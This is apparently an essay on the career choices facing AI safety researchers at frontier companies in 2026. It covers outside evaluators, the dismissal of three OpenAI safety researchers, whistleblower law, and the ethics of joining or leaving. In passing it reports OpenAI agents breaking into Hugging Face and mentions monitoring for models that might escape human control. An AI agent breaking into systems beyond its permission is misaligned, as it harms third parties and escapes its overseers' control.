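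Outside review has already corrected one impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No sentence in the public report was false, but an employee who read only that version would have come away too confident.

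Evaluators have interests and friends too. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the review. For instance, it let companies drop out silently. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The proposal might address some of these concerns.

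Outside review is less useful when social ties lead the reviewer to adopt the insider's view. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common, and an insider and an outsider each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a model is safe enough. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. That falls to 86% if the outsider simply adopts the insider's view half the time, and to 80% if the outsider always does, at which point the review adds nothing. A less expert reviewer from a different social circle can therefore be more useful than a better one from the insider's own, as long as they understand the evidence.

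Even independent reviewers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about talk of auditing AI companies. An embedded evaluator can check whether Anthropic's monitoring covers the models it is supposed to cover, much as an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules, but on the larger questions the evaluator mostly adds another expert opinion. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence so that anyone could argue about it.

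Embedded evaluators are most useful to a safety researcher for checking the facts behind the researcher's own judgement. If the researcher thinks their work helps because the company would catch a dangerous model in time, METR may find out whether it would. METR does not assess whether the researcher's work has lowered total risk, and none of the agreements includes such an assessment.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

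Outside review depends largely on employees being willing to talk to outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable.

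On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that the reason given for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job and that OpenAI gave no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor, and carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

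OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found that the people it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared or which rule they had broken.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An AI company has good reasons, including safety, to protect its secrets, and someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to reduce risk. A company can also enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose work is embarrassing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that members of the dismissed group had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Their involvement makes it more important to find out which account is right,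 but it isn't enough to settle the matter.

Whoever is right, other employees have learned that talking to an evaluator the company invited can end in dismissal, and they don't know what was off limits. If OpenAI had published the rule and the breach, a careful colleague could have kept talking to METR and stayed within the rule. Without those details, the safe course is to say less than the rules allow. For someone with $5 million in unvested shares, even a 2% chance of dismissal is an expected loss of $100,000, and the only benefit to the employee is a second opinion.

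Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes a letter in which the three researchers wrote that communications about their firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". The researchers know those colleagues, but they are also a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of those colleagues.

The November agreements with assessors make some conversations safer and others more awkward. An employee whom OpenAI has approved to talk to Apollo Research has clear permission. If someone without approval approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which will put off anyone who wanted to speak privately. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumors, but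 it may also keep an employee's uncorroborated warning from ever becoming public. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes many safety researchers but not most engineers. The company may not use a contract to stop them from telling certain people about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion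 in damage, from a single incident.

These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

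That list doesn't include METR, journalists, researchers at other companies or trusted friends, so the act doesn't directly protect the kind of conversation Korbak describes. The safest outside adviser is a lawyer, because federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about safety.

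These laws cover people who have seen a serious danger or a broken rule. A researcher who suspects that a well-made safeguard is encouraging managers to move faster has usually seen neither. They may lawfully discuss the general question with anyone, but they need the company's permission to discuss an unreleased model or a particular launch.

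## Joining, staying or leaving when the effect is uncertain

Someone who can't tell whether safety work helps still has to decide whether to take the job, and later whether to keep it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that the laboratory's work will continue anyway, and that the job would go to a rival without such scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

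A utilitarian judges an act only by its consequences, and so thinks George should obviously take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so they treat George's opposition to weapons as just one consideration, which other people's plans can outweigh at any time. Williams thought this was an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant living by the commitments that make a person who they are.

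The colleague's argument could also justify almost any job, because there is nearly always someone more eager to do it.

George would do good by helping to make weapons more slowly than his rival would, whereas a safety researcher does good by doing the job well. The next candidate for a safety post is probably another safety researcher rather than a zealot, which weakens the argument for taking the job to keep out someone worse. Williams also tells the reader what will happen if George refuses, but an applicant to an AI company has to guess.

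The closest match to George is an engineer who opposes the race to build powerful AI but takes a job training models to keep out someone more reckless. Safety staff can feel a similar pressure. Benton, formerly of Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

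Integrity can therefore be a reason to refuse a job even when its expected good outweighs its expected harm. But it doesn't count against every safety job, because people have different commitments. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might betray that commitment by staying away from the company where they could do most to prevent one. Carlsmith treats the morality of working for a harmful company as a separate question from whether the work does good, and has a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers at AI companies are doing good and are morally justified in working there. Carlsmith knows these people, though, and may judge them more kindly as a result.

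### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain to those in charge, which he called voice.

Hirschman began by asking why competition from lorries for freight had not forced Nigeria's railways to improve their poor service. The customers who cared most about good service were the most likely to make the railways change, but they switched to lorries and stopped complaining. The railways could do without their money because the state covered the losses.

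An AI company could lose its most worried researchers with little effect if it can hire others. Quitting puts pressure on a company only if it needs the people who leave, as OpenAI needed its early employees when they talked of quitting over a fundraising plan.

Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that keeps people in an organisation longer than they would otherwise stay, which gives their objections, or "voice", time to have an effect. Loyalty is most useful when managers believe that a loyal employee might still leave, because they can safely ignore someone who never will. An employee who resigns at the first disappointment has hardly used their voice.

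Loyalty can also make it too hard to leave. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened to them and then discounted them. Resigning would not have freed the officials from the war's effects, since they would still have lived in the country fighting it. The worse the war went, the more important it seemed to stay and prevent something even worse.

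AI safety staff are in much the same position, because a researcher who leaves Anthropic is still exposed to whatever Anthropic builds. If every piece of bad news about the company also counts as a reason to stay, nothing the researcher learns about it could lead them to leave.

### Advice for and against

80,000 Hours summed up its 2023 advice on working at a leading AI company as "it's complicated". It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were reasonably inclined towards safety, but would not recommend one over another. It expected many jobs improving models' abilities, especially junior ones, to do no harm. For people early in their careers, it put more weight on the skills and contacts they would gain than on the direct effect of their work.

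In August 2024, 80,000 Hours' recommendation was still "it's complicated", but its advice was more cautious. By then, OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, and several senior safety staff had left the company. 80,000 Hours now called it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI. It told readers to avoid most jobs outside safety, security and policy unless they trusted the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. It also thought that hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join.

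That article was still on 80,000 Hours' website in September 2026. The charity's newer guidance, *What should you do next?*, is partly for people who already have such jobs, and tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples come from OpenAI. Some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Two others left. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often speaking up or leaving achieves anything.

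Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic is harder to argue with, because Carlsmith accepts much of the case against the company. Carlsmith thinks that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The best plan Carlsmith can describe is either to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem quickly, under commercial pressure and with little chance to learn from fatal mistakes. Carlsmith also thinks that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies try.

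Carlsmith joined anyway to help write the description of how Claude should behave. A strong objection to this work is that most of the danger probably comes from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. Carlsmith gives this some weight but still thought the work worth trying. After years of writing about frontier AI companies from a distance, Carlsmith also wanted to see how one really makes its decisions. Carlsmith was unsure that Anthropic was the best place to be, but thought it "plausible enough to be worth getting more direct data on".

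Other people advise refusing every job at these companies, including safety jobs. They argue that the companies mainly speed up progress towards AI that nobody knows how to control, and that they will put any safety result that also makes models more useful straight into their next product. These critics judge a company mainly by whether it would notice that its safety efforts were failing and then stop, and they think no leading company would do both.

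They also doubt the usual reasons for working inside an AI company. A researcher who hopes to raise the alarm at a critical moment would need access to the most secret work, which companies reserve for senior staff. Raising the alarm publicly usually works only once, because managers can then move the person away from sensitive work. There may be no single critical moment, so a cautious insider could keep waiting for clearer evidence until it was too late. And anyone who wants to change the company's direction first has to rise within it without coming to share its outlook.

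OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026, though for weeks rather than years. This is some evidence against the claim that no company would ever stop. The point about senior access is harder to answer, and it applies most strongly to new recruits, who are the people asking for advice.

Carlsmith and those who would refuse to join an AI company agree that there is no plan, but they disagree about whether one more employee can improve the odds and whether that employee would notice if they weren't helping.

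### What a year inside is worth

The value of taking a safety job can depend heavily on whether the employee would notice the work backfiring. Suppose, for example, that a year in the job is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12, in some unit of risk reduction, and that staying out is worth 0. The expected value is then −1 for one year and −2 for two. An applicant who expected to learn nothing about the job's effect should turn it down.

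Now suppose the employee gets a warning at the end of the first year in 70% of harmful jobs, and a false alarm in 10% of helpful ones, and leaves whenever it comes. The first year is still worth −1. In the second year, the employee keeps a helpful job nine times in ten and a harmful one three times in ten, so joining is worth

−1 + ½(0.9 × 10) − ½(0.3 × 12) = +1.7

| What happens after one year | Value of joining for up to two years |
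|---|---|
| The employee stays, whatever they see | −2.0 |
| The employee learns for certain whether the job helps | +4.0 |
| The employee leaves on a warning that comes in 70% of harmful jobs and 10% of helpful ones | +1.7 |
| The employee gets the same warning but acts on it only half the time | −0.15 |
| The warning is noise, coming in 10% of jobs of either kind | −1.9 |

The job is worth taking only if the applicant can tell whether it helps. If false alarms stay at 10%, the warning has to catch about 42% of harmful jobs for the applicant to break even.

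The employee also has to act on the warning. With the better warning, joining is worthwhile only for someone who would leave at least 54% of the time after receiving it. Shares, friends and a sense of duty could easily make a person less likely to leave than that.

Real warnings are likely to be less reliable than this one. In the earlier invented figures, a company refuses a costly delay 70% of the time if safety staff have influence and 95% of the time if they don't. If the helpful jobs are those where staff have influence, an employee who leaves after such a refusal leaves seven in ten of them, and joining is worth only +0.2. If the employee instead leaves after the company refuses a cheap request, joining is worth −1.3, because even indifferent companies seldom refuse one.

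Learning matters this much only because the example starts close to an even balance. An applicant who was 60% confident that the job would help should expect +2.4 from two years even without learning anything. Joining would also be only slightly better than staying out, at 2.1 against 2.0, if the applicant in the example could do work worth +1 a year elsewhere and could move there after a warning.

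People sometimes defend jobs that make models more capable by citing what workers learn in them. 80,000 Hours quotes an adviser who reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the effort, while the safety field gains an experienced person. But frontier AI companies do much of the important work with far fewer researchers, so each researcher's share there is larger. 80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't say the argument is always wrong.

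### The July letter

In 2026, employees spoke out or quit in large numbers. On 28 July, staff at several companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the number later passed 1,300.

Workers at several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause.

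The letter is hard to describe as employees putting pressure on their leaders, because the signatories included Dario Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. They gave up nothing by endorsing it, so the endorsement resembles a token concession.

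Steps that required more sacrifice followed the letter, but another event could well have caused them. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July Altman was saying the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training and that companies might have to pace AI development. The break-in probably also prompted many people to sign the letter. The letter may still have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, because each could see that rivals had signed.

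### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed this, but felt they had to get there first because nobody else would be as responsible.

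Two senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, and the resignation gave them an audience they would not have had otherwise.

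*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and then published a plan to keep building, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

That plan came out on 12 September, four days after the resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models' abilities. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis,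 the chair of Google DeepMind, soon agreed that the pace should slow.

The timing suggests that Coxon had some effect. But Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind over "the last few months": AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He had also signed the July letter. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation, and quoted a venture capitalist who saw it as an attempt to concentrate power in Anthropic. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or the strength of its wording more than Amodei's beliefs.

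Similar warnings seven months earlier had achieved much less. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause that month.

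Sharma was more senior than Coxon and worked on safety, which Coxon did not. But Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, while Coxon made a direct accusation after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered, though a resignation seems likely to get more attention when people are already alarmed.

### Two departures from safety teams

Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to write on 11 September about having left Anthropic about two weeks earlier. Benton argued that governments won't restrain AI companies, that nobody outside the companies can see how fast the technology is moving, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton was about to join METR and wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

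A researcher who makes this move leaves the company but keeps much of the value of speaking up from inside it. A former insider knows where the company's weak points are likely to be, and METR can question the company without working for it. The day after Benton's essay, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, which brought METR into Anthropic. One researcher's change of employer is unlikely to have caused such a large arrangement overnight, but it did make METR better able to use the access.

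David Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public on 3 October in an essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson objected to the company's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

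OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that same week because it failed the company's own safety tests. The decision came before the essay, so the essay can't have caused it. A researcher who stayed could fairly cite the shelved launch as a reason for staying, while Robinson could answer that a careful company would not have come so close to launching the model.

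In the ten weeks or so between the disclosure of the break-in on 21 July and Robinson's essay, there were pauses, resignations, government reviews and preparations to sell shares, so almost anything a company did had several possible causes. The public record also over-represents people who leave publicly. Millions of people saw Coxon's posts, but if a researcher persuaded a manager to tighten a safeguard that same week, perhaps three people know. Someone comparing voice with exit from the news alone would therefore underrate voice, and would also overrate exit because most people who leave do so quietly.

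### Role, company and seniority

Coxon's work at Anthropic made its models more capable, so the departure may have slowed the company very slightly even if nobody had read the posts. Benton was a safety researcher there, and a safety researcher who resigns has to achieve enough elsewhere to make up for the work they stop doing at the company.

The effect also depends on the type of safety job. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft does good at any company, however irresponsible, while a communications job does good only if the company does. It has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try for other roles. An applicant who accepts a different role would need to reassess its likely effect from scratch.

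80,000 Hours advises people to prefer companies that acknowledge the risks and have teams working on them. That is sensible for anyone who needs managers to listen. But those companies already employ the most safety researchers, so one more may add less. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic employs too much of the field's talent, which could make people think alike, discourage them from criticising the company and leave the field very vulnerable if Anthropic goes wrong. A researcher might do more at a company with a small safety team, provided its leaders let the team do its work.

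Senior staff see more and have more influence, and their departures can hurt a company. A junior employee has little effect either way. In the invented example, their year might be worth +1 or −1.2 instead of +10 or −12. A bad year therefore does little damage, and what the employee learns can guide a more important choice later. By the time they are senior, though, they will have more shares and more friends at the company, and will probably find it harder to act on a warning.

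Safety researchers have better options outside AI companies than they did in 2023, including METR, Apollo Research, government institutes, universities and think tanks. Some research still needs the newest models and a great deal of computing power, so it is much easier to do inside a company. Researchers who could do their work nearly as well elsewhere have a weaker reason to accept the risks of joining. Employees with good job options elsewhere can also speak more freely at work.

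### Terms to settle before the first day

An applicant with an offer is in an unusually good position to bargain. The company has just decided it wants this person, and the applicant doesn't yet have colleagues to disappoint or shares to lose. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as a sign that they are short of talent.

Carlsmith used this position to agree on rules for public writing before starting. Other applicants could ask how much computing power their team will get each quarter, who can move them to product work, and whether they may talk to outside evaluators without asking first. A written quarterly figure would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose promised 20% of computing power came without a schedule. A junior applicant with many close competitors can ask for less, but even a refusal is informative, particularly if the company could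 easily have granted the request.

The applicant can also decide in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith has said publicly that being unable to do roughly the public writing Carlsmith wants to do would be a strong reason to go. Carlsmith also arranged to be financially comfortable with leaving and with Anthropic's shares losing value.

A good condition is one that would often be met if the job were harmful but rarely if it were helpful. "The company releases a model I have doubts about" is a poor one, because that will happen at almost any company. Better ones might be "Managers move half my team to product work for more than six months" or "The company launches a model that failed a test it had promised to treat as decisive". An outsider with access could confirm either of these, which makes them harder for the employee to explain away. A fixed review date also helps, because a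 slow decline may never meet any single condition.

Resigning automatically would be a mistake, because warnings can be false alarms. But in the invented example, a job that produces the better warning has an 87.5% chance of being harmful, so the employee should need a strong new argument to stay. They might give managers a month to respond, tell them that leaving is a possibility, and discuss the reply with someone outside the company, within the limits of confidentiality. In the same example, if no warning comes, the job still has a 25% chance of being harmful.

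Savings make a plan to resign believable to both the employee and their managers. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested having enough to live on for 6 to 12 months. Employees also need to check the terms of leaving before their first day. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreements existed. A researcher who had planned to resign and speak out if things went wrong could have learned only when leaving that speaking out would cost them money.
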